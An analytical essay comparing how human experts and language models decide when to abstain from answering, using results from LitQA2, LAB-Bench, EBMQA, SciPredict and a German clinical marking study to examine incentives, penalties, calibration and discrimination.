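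Precision is also a poor basis for calling a system "superhuman". The original PaperQA, an earlier version of the system, had a precision of 76.5 percent on LitQA2, a little above the experts' average. But it answered only 36.7 percent of the questions correctly and declined about half. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it would have scored about 25 points to the experts' 44. Its higher precision doesn't show that it reads the literature better than a biologist, because a system can raise its precision just by declining more questions.

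### What the experts earned for guessing

Skarlinski and colleagues paid the biologists a base sum of $3 to $6 for each question, plus a bonus for each correct answer. The size of the bonus depended on the "overall score" for the quiz:

- at 80 percent or more, the bonus equaled the base sum
- from 60 to 80 percent, it was half the base sum
- below 60 percent, it was $1

Some biologists also got $150 for finishing a quiz. The paper describes the payment scheme as a way to get people to answer as many questions correctly as possible. It deducts nothing for a wrong answer, so someone who wants the most money should never decline to answer.

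The tiers complicate this because the description doesn't say whether "overall score" means accuracy or precision. For example, a biologist with a base sum of $6 might be certain of 15 of 20 answers and have a one-in-four chance on each of the other five. The table gives her expected bonus.

| What she does with the five | Bonus if the score is accuracy | Bonus if the score is precision |
|---|---|---|
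| Declines all five | $45 | $90 |
| Guesses on all five | $87 | $87 |

If the score is accuracy, declining leaves her at 75 percent and on the lower bonus, while a single lucky guess takes her to 80 percent and doubles the rate on every right answer. Guessing nearly doubles what she can expect to earn. If the score is precision, declining all five is slightly better than guessing on all five, but guessing on three is best, because 15 out of 18 is still above 80 percent and any lucky guess earns another $6. The scheme therefore rewarded some blind guessing on either reading, and a great deal of it if the score is accuracy, which is the likelier reading.

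The experts were paid to take chances, but PaperQA2 had no such incentive. It was instructed to reply "I cannot answer" if the passages it had found were insufficient, and warned that its text would go directly onto Wikipedia. Although both had the same option to abstain, the argument's third premise, that experts and models face the same choice, therefore fails for the test most often cited as a direct comparison.

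The experts still declined about one question in twelve, which cost them money if they were scored on accuracy. Some may not have worked out the incentives, and others may have disliked submitting an answer they couldn't support.

LitQA2's intentionally unanswerable questions further complicate estimates of how often experts abstained, because abstaining on them counts as correct. If 10 of 100 questions were unanswerable and an expert chose "Insufficient information" on those 10 and on 8 others, she would have abstained 18 times, but dividing her accuracy by her precision would imply only 8 abstentions. LitQA2 probably had few such questions. PaperQA2's accuracy and precision imply that it declined 22.5 percent of the time, close to the reported 21.9 percent, and many credited abstentions would have made the difference larger.

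A few unanswerable questions would not have made declining worthwhile either. If a question has a 5 percent chance of being unanswerable, declining earns an expected 0.05 points instead of 0. A blind guess among four options would still earn nearly five times as much if wrong answers carried no penalty.

### How much of the gap caution could explain

The experts may have had lower precision because they were worse than PaperQA2 at finding answers or at recognizing bad ones. They may also have answered questions they would have skipped if errors had carried a penalty. LitQA2 had no round in which people rated their confidence, so the published figures can't separate these explanations, but they limit how much of the gap each could account for.

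The experts would have had to withhold another 13.6 answers per 100 questions to match PaperQA2's coverage of 78.1 percent. Their precision would then have depended on how many of those withheld answers were right.

| Share of the withheld answers that were right | Experts' precision at PaperQA2's coverage |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| 25% (blind guesses among four options) | 82% |
| 50% | 78% |
| 74% (withheld at random) | 74% |

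If the experts' shakiest answers were blind guesses and the experts knew which ones they were, greater caution would have raised their precision from 74 to 82 percent, closing about three-quarters of the gap with PaperQA2. To overtake PaperQA2, they would have had to withhold answers that were right less than about one time in twelve, which is worse than guessing. That is possible, because the question writers took care to make the wrong options plausible, and Koriat and Goldsmith's students did very badly on misleading questions. But it would be strange for experts who had a week to answer and access to a library.

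The remaining 3 points are well inside the margin of error on the experts' precision, which is about 7 points either way. PaperQA2 may have had no more knowledge than the biologists and just guessed less often, or it may have been better at telling good answers from bad. The data fit either explanation. I lean toward a mixture, because the incentive to guess was real but some of the experts' errors must have been honest mistakes.

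PaperQA2's caution depended partly on its settings. When Skarlinski and colleagues varied the number of passage summaries the system could consult while writing its answer, 15 gave the highest precision and 5 gave the highest accuracy. A developer can quickly move the system along its error–coverage curve. The nine biologists were offered only one bonus scheme, so we don't know how far a different one would have moved them along theirs.

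### Newer systems and the other biology tests

Systems newer than PaperQA2 (2024) answer more LitQA2 questions correctly. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, describes a tool that searches the biology literature on behalf of AI agents. The paper tested the tool with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 91 LitQA2 questions whose source papers were freely available. The model had to write its own answer instead of choosing from a list, and it could abstain.

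| GPT-5.4's source of information | Coverage | Precision | Accuracy | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 100% | 17.6% | 17.6% | −65 |
| Web search | 92.3% | 76.2% | 70.3% | 48 |
| The Librarian tool | 95.6% | 82.6% | 78.9% | 62 |

With the tool, GPT-5.4 answered more often than the nine biologists and was right 11 points more often, without a list of answer options to guess from. The comparison is loose because it covers only the 91 questions with accessible papers, and another language model marked the answers. *AstaBench* (2025), a test suite for AI research agents, also gives its paper-finding system LitQA2 questions without the answer options, and reports results very similar to PaperQA2's.

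GPT-5.4's result from memory alone is the most worrying in the table. It answered all 91 questions and got 16 right. A system that accurately estimated its own accuracy would decline nearly all of them if the penalty for a wrong answer were more than about a fifth of a point.

LitQA2 is part of LAB-Bench, a larger set of biology tests on which human experts' coverage, precision and accuracy were also measured. *EMBL AI Librarian* gives results for four of the other tests, which cover database lookup, fixing laboratory protocols, working with DNA and protein sequences, and planning molecular cloning. The table shows averages across these four tests. The Librarian row uses only the public questions, roughly 80 percent of the total, while the other rows use the full set.

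| | Coverage | Precision | Accuracy | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 88.0% | 83.0% | 73.2% | 58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.7% | 59.6% | 35.1% | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 70.2% | 49.0% | 35.2% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.9% | 58.3% | 50.5% | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 with the Librarian tool | 92.7% | 58.3% | 54.6% | 17 |

Of all the questions, GPT-5.4 declined 14 percent and answered 35 percent incorrectly, while the experts declined 12 percent and answered 15 percent incorrectly. A model that is right less often should decline more questions. GPT-5.4 therefore declined too few, although its rate was close to the experts' and so about right by the looser version of the argument.

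The cloning questions show this most clearly. The experts answered 82 percent of them with a precision of 73 percent, and GPT-5.4 answered 91 percent with a precision of 47 percent. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5.4 would have scored higher by declining all of them. The extra reading it did with the Librarian tool raised the share it answered to 97 percent, but its precision stayed at 47 percent.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model, gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5.4 because it abstained far more often. Its accuracy was 15 points lower, but the two models would score the same with a penalty of about 1.1 per wrong answer, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score higher with any larger penalty. It seems to abstain too often when compared with the experts, but given how often its answers were wrong, it probably should have abstained even more.

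### What doctors would have said about the questions they skipped

Avnat, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of large language models in numerical vs. semantic medical knowledge*, gave two physicians and four medical students in their clinical years 100 numerical questions with "I do not know" as an option. The participants then had to guess on every question for which they had chosen that option, which the biologists who took LitQA2 were never asked to do. The questions came from EBMQA, a test of 105,222 short questions generated from a database of medical findings that belongs to Kahun, a company that employs several of the researchers.

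One EBMQA question asks whether the association between factor V deficiency, a bleeding disorder, and a clot in the veins of the brain is high (more than 42 percent of cases), medium (5 to 42 percent) or low (under 5 percent). The boundaries come from the spread of values in Kahun's database. A doctor might know that such clots are uncommon in these patients but not know whether the figure is above or below 5 percent. Some of the "I do not know" responses therefore probably came from respondents who had useful knowledge.

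The participants got 82.3 percent of the questions they chose to answer right, and 78.2 percent of all 100 once they had guessed on the rest. Avnat and colleagues call both figures accuracy, but the first is precision in the terms used here. Together, the two figures link the share of questions skipped, *a*, to the success rate on them, *s*:

*78.2 = 82.3 × (1 − a) + s × a*, so *s = 82.3 − 4.1/a*

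| Share of questions skipped | Share of the skipped questions they would have got right |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0% |
| 8% | 31% |
| 13% | 51% |
| 20% | 62% |
| 30% | 69% |

The experts must have skipped at least 5 percent of the questions, since *s* can't be negative, and at least 8 percent if their guesses were no worse than picking one of three ranges at random. Whatever the true rate, they did worse on the questions they skipped than on those they answered. This supports the premise that experts abstain well, but how strongly depends on the rate. With a penalty of 1, skipping was the right choice if they skipped 8 percent, but it would have lost them points if they skipped 20 percent, because most of the answers they withheld would have been correct.

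The participants were unpaid and nobody told them the penalty for a wrong answer, so their performance cannot be judged against one. They are also a limited sample of medical expertise, because four of the six were students.

#### Two models with different habits

Avnat and colleagues gave the same 100 questions to Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, leading models of early 2024, and tried four orderings of the answer options. When the models could decline to answer, Claude 3 Opus was right on 64 percent of the questions it answered and GPT-4 on 56 percent, both well below the humans. When they could not decline, Claude's accuracy was 5 percentage points lower and GPT-4's was 2.5 points lower, but neither change was significant.

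Applying the same formula to the models is risky because they answered afresh in each condition instead of guessing on the questions they had declined. GPT-4 declined 3.6 percent of questions on a much larger set. If it declined the same share of the 100 questions, the formula gives an impossible accuracy of minus 14 percent on those it declined, so its answers must have shifted for reasons unrelated to declining.

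The larger set, of 22,000 numerical questions, tells more about how the two models differed.

| | Coverage | Precision | Accuracy | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 63.7% | 61.3% | 39.0% | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 96.4% | 56.7% | 54.7% | 13 |

Claude declined ten times as many questions as GPT-4, yet the two models scored almost the same with a penalty of 1. GPT-4 scores higher when the penalty is below about 0.92, and Claude scores higher when it is above that. Abstention rates of 4 percent and 36 percent can evidently be about equally good, even for models of similar ability.

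Claude's 4.6-point lead in precision came mostly from the questions it declined to answer. The journal version of the study, *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge* (2025), compares the models on the 13,867 questions that both answered. Claude was right on 61.2 percent of these and GPT-4 on 59.5 percent, a lead of only 1.7 points. Comparing a cautious model with experts requires the same care, because the experts may have answered questions that the model declined.

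Subtracting the questions both models answered from each model's total shows how each did where the other declined. GPT-4 answered 7,348 questions that Claude declined and got 51.5 percent right, 8 points lower than on the questions both answered. The questions Claude declined were therefore harder for GPT-4 too, but only somewhat. GPT-4 declined 785 questions, and Claude also declined 647 of those. Claude answered the other 138 and got 92 of them (two-thirds) right, which it would have missed if it had abstained whenever GPT-4 did.

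Avnat and colleagues found no significant correlation, across groups of medical disorders, between how often either model answered and how often it was right. Both models' abstention rates did vary with the type of question. Claude declined only 5 percent of the questions that asked for words instead of numbers, such as where on the body a skin lesion usually appears, and its precision was 7 points higher on those questions.

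### Doctors and models marking the same answers

In a third comparison, specialists marked answers given by others. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) took 3,800 fill-in-the-blank questions from German medical students' revision flashcards. Five small or mid-sized language models filled in the blanks. Ten physicians and nine language models then marked each answer "correct", "incorrect" or "abstain". Markers were meant to abstain when they lacked the expertise to judge an answer confidently. All ten physicians marked a core set of 200 questions. Two physicians marked each of the remaining questions, and the tenth physician stepped in if they could not settle on a mark.

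The physicians agreed on about 84 percent of the marks that neither of a pair had declined to give. Since most of the answers were wrong, two markers would often agree by chance, and researchers correct for this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

The physicians' average kappa was 0.61, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Researchers conventionally describe that level of agreement as substantial. The physicians agreed much less about which questions were hard, scoring 0.21 on a related scale.

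Philipp and colleagues sorted the questions into four groups by the physicians' average difficulty rating and compared how often each marker abstained. The last column gives agreement with the physicians' consensus on the core questions. The physicians' figure comes from comparing each physician with the other nine.

| Marker | Easiest | Second | Third | Hardest | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
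| Physicians (median rate) | 2.7% | 4.7% | 6.0% | 13.7% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.4% | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.9% | 3.7% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.3% | 7.7% | 7.0% | 7.5% | 0.33 |

The typical physician abstained five times as often on the hardest questions as on the easiest. Seven of the nine models, including four not shown in the table, abstained on at most 0.51 percent of the answers. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini marked all 19,000 answers.

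Of the nine models, the two whose abstention rates were closest to the physicians' also agreed with them least, so a hospital that chose its automatic marker by matching abstention rates would pick one of the worst two. Gemini 3 Flash never abstained and agreed with the consensus almost as well as a physician did. The kappas slightly understate its performance because they leave out any answer that a marker declined. The physicians could skip the cases they were least sure of, while Gemini 3 Flash was assessed on every case.

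#### The spread among the physicians

The physicians' abstention rates varied widely around the median. On the hardest questions, the middle half of the rates ranged from 7.5 to 41.3 percent. Anyone who wanted to hold a model to "the physicians' rate" would have to choose where in that range to set the standard.

Some of this variation must come from specialty. Most of the ten worked in neurology and at least one in pediatrics, while the flashcards cover the whole medical curriculum. The physicians also saw different questions outside the core set. Still, they are all qualified and followed the same written rules, and the first premise holds only if such physicians abstain about equally often.

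Part of the rise with difficulty may also result from the method. A neurologist who meets an unfamiliar question about skin disease is likely both to rate it as hard and to decline to mark the answers. In most cases, the difficulty groups are based on average ratings from at least two physicians, which weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

#### What the models had in front of them

The physicians and the models followed the same rules for marking, but the models' instructions also assigned them the role of a medically knowledgeable person with experience in marking exam answers. The instructions later told them to abstain only if they lacked the necessary medical expertise, a condition that a model playing this role would rarely meet. Philipp and colleagues also ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings where they could choose. They showed every marker a reference answer, which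 may have made marking more like comparing two phrases than practicing medicine.

The rules set no penalty for a wrong mark. Gemini 3 Flash matched the consensus on 88 percent of the core answers, so with a penalty of 1, it would have been right never to abstain if its confidence in each mark was above 50 percent. With a penalty of 9, it should have abstained whenever its confidence was below 90 percent, which would have meant declining many of the answers. The zeros in the table don't show whether the model would have abstained if it had been told the penalty.

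#### How the consensus treats abstentions

Philipp and colleagues set the answer key by majority vote among the physicians who gave a definite mark, excluding those who abstained. If eight of the ten physicians declined to judge an answer and the other two called it correct, the key would list it as correct. A model that also abstained would get no credit, because the comparison excludes model abstentions too.

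This matters more outside the core set, where only two physicians marked most questions. If one abstained, the other's mark counted as the majority and became the key. The comparison excluded the 374 answers, out of 19,000, on which physicians reached no majority. Abstaining was probably the most sensible response for many of these. The procedure makes sense for producing a usable set of marks, but it removes the cases most useful for studying abstention.

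Philipp and colleagues note that the physicians' figures summarize ten individual rates, while each model's figure pools all its marks, and that the study is not a matched test of how well people and models judge their own uncertainty. They also caution that how often a marker abstains doesn't show whether it abstains when it would otherwise be wrong.

Their second caution matters more to anyone considering using such a model with physicians as backup. Gemini 3 Flash disagreed with the consensus on about 12 of every 100 core answers. Suppose its developers made it pass 6 in every 100 to a physician, roughly the median physician's own rate on the third group of questions. On average, the physician would see fewer than one of the 12 disagreements if the model chose at random, and six if it chose perfectly.

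## Whether experts judge the limits of their knowledge better than models

The argument's second premise is that experts abstain well, meaning that they decline to answer questions they would probably get wrong. Researchers can test this directly by having experts answer every question and rate their confidence in each answer, then checking whether the answers they trust least are the ones they get wrong. *SciPredict* did this with scientists who predicted the results of experiments, and gave 15 AI models the same questions. Its results are easy to misread if calibration is confused with discrimination.

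### Calibration and discrimination

An expert can have either calibration (stated confidence that matches their success rate) or discrimination (the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones) without having the other.

Suppose a botanist and a zoologist each get 60 of 100 questions right. The botanist says she is 60 percent sure of every answer. She is perfectly calibrated, but her ratings don't help anyone find her 40 mistakes. The zoologist says he is 95 percent sure of 50 answers and gets 45 of them right. He says he is 80 percent sure of the other 50 and gets only 15 right. He is badly overconfident, but someone who knew his record could read his "95 percent" as 90 percent and his "80 percent" as 30 percent.

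The table shows what each would score by answering only when their confidence is above the abstention threshold.

| Penalty λ | Botanist | Zoologist, using his own figures | Zoologist, using corrected figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 0 | −60 | 30 |
| 5 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The botanist can only answer every question or none. The zoologist scores very poorly when the penalty for a wrong answer is 3, because he wrongly thinks his weaker answers are above the 75 percent confidence threshold. Once someone corrects his confidence estimates, he does at least as well as the botanist at any penalty.

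For abstention, the most important skill is discrimination, which means being more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. Without it, an expert might as well choose at random which questions to decline. Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, matters for setting the cut-off, but it is easier to fix. A record of past answers is enough to correct an expert who discriminates well but is poorly calibrated, while no correction can show which questions to decline if the expert is 60 percent confident in every answer.

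A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random ratings would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect discrimination would give 1. The botanist's AUROC is 0.5 and the zoologist's is 0.81.

Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the actual success rate, would reverse their ranking. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), which compares ways of estimating a model's confidence, highlights the best AUROC in its full results but not the lowest calibration error. Methods that give every answer nearly the same score can bring that error close to zero, as the botanist does.

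The Brier score combines both skills. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. It splits into three parts:

*Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty*

Reliability is the squared calibration error, and resolution measures how far the success rate at each confidence level is from the overall rate. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy, and is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, for both experts. The botanist scores 0 − 0 + 0.24, or 0.24. The zoologist scores 0.126 − 0.090 + 0.24, or about 0.28. The botanist therefore has the better Brier score, although the zoologist would be more useful to anyone who could correct his figures.

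*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) applied this split to two reasoning models and found that their stated confidence was systematically too high and did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. A probe, which estimates confidence from a model's internal activity, had almost no reliability error and better resolution. A developer may therefore be able to learn more about a model's chance of being right than its stated confidence shows.

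Part of the problem is that models tend to give only a few high confidence values. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) calculates how much this worsens their scores. If a model never gives a confidence below 80 percent, its expected Brier score on an answer with a 30 percent chance of being right is at least 0.5², or 0.25, higher than if it had given 30 percent.

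### What SciPredict found

*SciPredict* has 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, all from papers published after March 2025 so that the models would not have seen the results in training. In one experiment, researchers tested two species of capuchin monkey by scattering apple pieces in a small area and setting out puzzle boxes with food inside. The test-taker must predict which species will be more tolerant of company and better at solving the puzzles. About 40 percent of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest require a short explanation or a number.

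The questions cover 33 subfields. The published percentages are consistent with a panel of 39 people, and the scores are consistent with one expert answering each question, which would mean about ten questions per expert. Experts were matched to subfields only loosely, since zoology appears among the specialties of the people who answered questions on optics and on quantum physics.

Experts gave an answer and explained it. On a scale of 1 to 5, they then rated their confidence in the answer, the question's difficulty, and its feasibility, meaning how predictable the outcome was without running the experiment. They answered again after reading background knowledge compiled by other specialists. Models did the same tasks, including the ratings. Every question got an expert's answer, so this was forced answering.

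The experts got 82 of the 405 questions (20 percent) right at the first attempt. The models scored between 14 and 26 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro scored highest. The next table compares the experts' ratings with those of GPT-5.2, which had almost the same overall accuracy as the experts. GPT-5.2's figures are averages over three runs.

| Rating | Experts, by feasibility | Experts, by confidence | GPT-5.2, by feasibility | GPT-5.2, by confidence |
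|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 3% of 65 | 12% of 50 | hardly used | hardly used |
| 2 | 6% of 135 | 13% of 96 | 9% of 64 | 8% of 83 |
| 3 | 12% of 49 | 17% of 92 | 16% of 31 | 0% of 1 |
| 4 | 27% of 107 | 29% of 147 | 23% of 301 | 24% of 318 |
| 5 (highest) | 76% of 49 | 30% of 20 | 34% of about 7 | hardly used |

*SciPredict* summarizes the experts' accuracy as rising from about 5 to about 80 percent as their feasibility ratings increase. The 5 percent matches the two lowest ratings combined, and the 80 percent is the accuracy for the top rating group after the experts read the background knowledge. Still, the experts' ratings separated predictable experiments from unpredictable ones very well, with an AUROC of 0.83 calculated from these counts.

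The experts' confidence ratings did much worse, with an AUROC of 0.62. When the experts were very confident in an answer, they were wrong 14 times out of 20. GPT-5.2's confidence ratings have an AUROC of about 0.58, so the experts were barely ahead on this measure. The experts' accuracy moved in the expected direction with their ratings of confidence, difficulty and feasibility, but the difference was large only for feasibility. *SciPredict* describes the experts as strongly calibrated on all three.

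The models' ratings also carried some information. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose steadily with its feasibility rating, from 9 to 34 percent, but it gave about three-quarters of the questions the same rating of 4. Other models' ratings were even more concentrated. Qwen 3 235B rated its confidence very high for about 312 of its 405 answers, and 17 percent of those were correct.

### Why the feasibility ratings worked

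One possible explanation is that some experts found the answers, or something close to them. A question from particle physics asks for a ratio measured in collisions between gold nuclei. The expert predicted 0.4, the top of the accepted range of 0.25 to 0.40, and rated the question very feasible. The expert's written explanation cites an earlier measurement from the same detector, and its second version includes a figure number, so this expert seems to have had the literature at hand. The researchers turned off web search for all the models.

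An expert who finds a closely related result will naturally call the outcome predictable and will usually be right. If many experts did this, the top group's 76 percent partly reflects successful searches. Knowing when a search has succeeded helps people decide when to answer, and the biologists who took LitQA2 needed that skill too. But comparing experts who could search with models that could not is unfair to the models, which might have rated feasibility better with the same access.

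The order of the ratings could also have helped, but it can't explain much of the difference. In the published example, the expert rated feasibility once, after giving both answers and reading the background knowledge, so that rating may have been better informed. The experts' second confidence ratings were also better informed, yet they hardly improved. Accuracy ranged from 10 to 33 percent across the five levels.

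The experts achieved some of the separation by recognizing types of question. They got only 9 percent of the numerical questions right, against 27 percent of the multiple-choice ones, and they rated the numerical ones less feasible. They also got only 9 percent right in chemistry, which they rated less feasible than biology or physics. Still, they scored no higher than 27 percent in any format or field, so knowing the type of question would not have been enough to pick out a group with a 76 percent success rate.

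The most important factor was probably that the feasibility rating applies to the question rather than to the expert's own answer. A physicist can know that an effect has never been consistent across laboratories and still find her own prediction convincing once she has reasoned her way to it. Asking her whether anyone could predict the result, rather than how sure she is, draws her attention away from that reasoning and toward how such experiments usually turn out.

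The top group had only 49 answers. If they were independent, the 95 percent interval for the group's accuracy would be 62 to 85 percent, but the true uncertainty is larger because each expert gave several answers. Even 62 percent is far above anything the models achieved with their own ratings.

### From a rating to a decision

If the experts had answered only the questions they rated 5 for feasibility, they would have answered 49 of 405, for a coverage of 12 percent. Even the rounded summary figures rule out high coverage. If experts get 80 percent right on a share *c* of the questions and at least 5 percent on the rest, and 20 percent overall, then

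*0.80c + 0.05(1 − c) ≤ 0.20*

so *c* can't be more than 20 percent. Experts with excellent discrimination still have to decline most of a test this hard.

This table gives the results of several possible policies, using the experts' first answers.

| Questions the experts answer | Answered | Right | Wrong | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 405 | 82 | 323 | −241 |
| Feasibility 4 or 5 | 156 | 66 | 90 | −24 |
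| Feasibility 5 | 49 | 37 | 12 | **25** |
| Confidence 4 or 5 | 167 | 48 | 119 | −71 |
| Confidence 5 | 20 | 6 | 14 | −8 |

Answering only the most feasible questions earns points if the penalty for a wrong answer is no more than about 3. If the experts had chosen questions by their confidence ratings instead, they would have lost points at every possible cut-off with a penalty of 1, so declining the whole test would have scored higher.

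Whether these experts would have abstained well therefore depends on whether they would have acted on their confidence in their answers or on their judgment of how predictable the outcomes were, and nobody asked them to act on either. Koriat and Goldsmith's account suggests they would have relied on confidence in their best candidate answer. That is worrying, because a scientist who did so on *SciPredict* would have ignored the best evidence she had, her judgment of predictability. But an experienced researcher who thinks an outcome is unpredictable may refuse to predict it, however plausible her own guess seems. The ratings can't show which judgment the experts would have followed.

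GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were right less than half the time at every confidence and feasibility rating they used. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, they should have declined all 405 questions and scored 0. The experts were right no more often overall, but they could have earned 25 points because they could identify a small group of their answers that were mostly right.

*GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark in which each question reveals clues from hard to easy, and the aim is to answer correctly as early as possible. The study compared models with people in live contests and recorded both confidence and timing. A player who waits for another clue is abstaining for the moment, so researchers can see how people act on their uncertainty as well as how they describe it. A version with specialist questions could show whether a scientist's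 decisions follow her sense of what is predictable or her confidence in her own answer.

### Expert ratings and the models' answers

The experts' feasibility ratings also predicted which questions the models would get right. The table shows the results for a strong model and a weak one.

| Experts' feasibility rating | Experts | Claude Opus 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 12% | 13% |
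| 2 | 6% | 19% | 12% |
| 3 | 12% | 15% | 12% |
| 4 | 27% | 27% | 14% |
| 5 | 76% | 48% | 28% |

Opus 4.5's feasibility ratings separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.53, and its confidence ratings had an AUROC of about 0.56. The experts rated feasibility without seeing any of the model's answers, and their ratings had an AUROC of about 0.64. A developer deciding when to trust Opus 4.5 on these questions would therefore have learned more from the experts' ratings than from the model's.

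This is the best evidence so far that expert judgment can help decide when a model should abstain. It supports using the experts' ratings to help estimate the model's chance of being right, which is a weaker claim than the argument's conclusion. *SciPredict* itself treats the expert baseline as a reference point for calibration and expects models can exceed human performance.

Copying the experts' best policy would not have helped Opus 4.5. On the 49 questions the experts rated most feasible, it got about 23 right and 26 wrong. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, it would have lost about 2 points by answering them, whereas the experts gained 25.

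A smaller penalty reverses the difference on the questions that the experts rated 1 or 2. The experts got 5 percent of those 200 questions right, and Opus 4.5 got 17 percent. With a penalty of 0.1, the threshold is 9 percent, so if the questions are treated as a group, the experts should decline them and the model should answer them. These measured probabilities lead to the same kind of disagreement as the invented ones in the earlier example, where a biologist and a system should abstain on opposite questions.

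### How well clinicians know when they are wrong

*The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment that measured something closer to a decision to abstain. Internal medicine residents were asked whether they wanted to consult extra resources for each case. They said yes for 59 percent of the cases they diagnosed correctly and 68 percent of those they got wrong, a difference that was not statistically significant.

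If the residents had deferred every case on which they wanted help, they would have deferred 63 percent of cases. The published percentages imply that their accuracy would have risen only from roughly 56 percent on all cases to roughly 62 percent on those they kept. Their requests for help would therefore have been a poor guide to when they needed it. However, wanting to look something up is different from declining to diagnose, since a careful doctor may check an answer she is fairly sure of.

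The residents found the cases they got right substantially less complex than the ones they got wrong, and put substantially less effort into them. As with the scientists, their impression of a problem was informative about whether they had got it right, but their wish for help hardly reflected that impression.

Confidence was even less informative when the researchers compared one resident with another. Differences in average confidence accounted for only 3 percent of the variation in average accuracy, so the more confident residents were hardly more accurate than their colleagues. This comparison doesn't test whether each resident trusted her right diagnoses more than her wrong ones. A resident who is confident about everything could still be slightly less confident about her mistakes.

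Differences between members also matter on an expert panel. If confidence barely predicts which members are more accurate, those who abstain most are not necessarily those who know least.

#### Hard and misleading cases

Doctors tend to adjust their confidence too little when cases get harder. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, interns diagnosed 65 percent of easy cases correctly and 40 percent of difficult ones. Their accuracy fell by more than a third, but their average confidence fell by only about 15 percent, from 6.3 to 5.4.

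The same problem appears in *Effect of Intolerance of Uncertainty and Resource Consumption on Therapeutic Strategies*, in which 127 physiotherapists assessed three virtual patients. On the easy case, 94.5 percent chose the same diagnosis, and average confidence was 76. On the medium and difficult cases, only 44 and 42 percent chose the most popular diagnosis. If each patient had one correct diagnosis, most of the physiotherapists must have been wrong on each of these two cases, yet average confidence was 62 and 63. If those ratings are read as percentages, they were at least 18 and 21 points too high.

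Some cases mislead experts into trusting the wrong answer. *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* used seven cases and a confidence scale from 1 to 10. Average confidence was highest, at 7.2, on the case that the most participants got right (70 percent). But it was 6.3 on a case that 35 percent got right and 6.1 on one that 54 percent got right. Someone who used these averages to decide which of those two cases to refer would have referred the one that more participants got right. Koriat and Goldsmith's misleading questions had much the same effect on students.

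Confidence can be much more useful in a familiar visual task. *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, a European study of facial melanoma, found that diagnoses made with high confidence were right 76 to 80 percent of the time, and that this varied little between groups with very different levels of experience. With a penalty of up to about 3 for a wrong diagnosis, giving those diagnoses would have been better than abstaining. An experienced dermatologist and a junior colleague could apparently use a high confidence rating in much the same way, although the experienced dermatologist might be highly confident in more cases.

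#### What feedback can teach

Weather forecasters are the standard example of experts whose stated probabilities closely match how often events happen. The usual explanation is that they get quick and frequent feedback. A forecaster who gives a 70 percent chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and makes hundreds of such forecasts a year. A doctor in an emergency department may never learn whether a diagnosis was right, because a patient who doesn't return may have recovered or gone elsewhere.

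The study of medical interns tested this remedy with a small amount of feedback. One group received feedback on their performance, another received what the researchers called information feedback, and a third received none. The figures show the share of the variation in accuracy explained by a linear relationship with confidence.

| | No feedback | Performance feedback | Information feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
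| Easy cases | 6% | 11% | 22% |
| Difficult cases | 1% | 2% | 1% |

Feedback strengthened the relationship on easy cases but not on difficult ones, where doctors most need to recognize their limits. A short experiment is a weak test of what a forecaster learns over years, so the explanation may still be right. The result suggests, though, that a good record on routine problems does not guarantee good judgment about unusual ones.

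In most specialist benchmarks, many questions come from areas where experts have never received prompt feedback, which makes it hard for them to judge the limits of their knowledge. A virologist may be excellent at predicting whether a routine culture will grow but poor at judging whether she has correctly answered an obscure question about a virus she has never handled. Researchers who want experts who abstain at the right times should look for people who regularly learn how their predictions on similar questions turned out.

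### Comparisons of people and models

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues compared three older models, including GPT-4o, with people, who tend to be underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones. The models' confidence varied less with difficulty than people's does, and it changed when the prompt told a model to answer as an expert or as a layman. Such an instruction gives the model no new facts, so a change in confidence need not mean the model is more or less likely to be right. This is another reason for caution about the German flashcard study, which instructed the models to act as medically knowledgeable markers.

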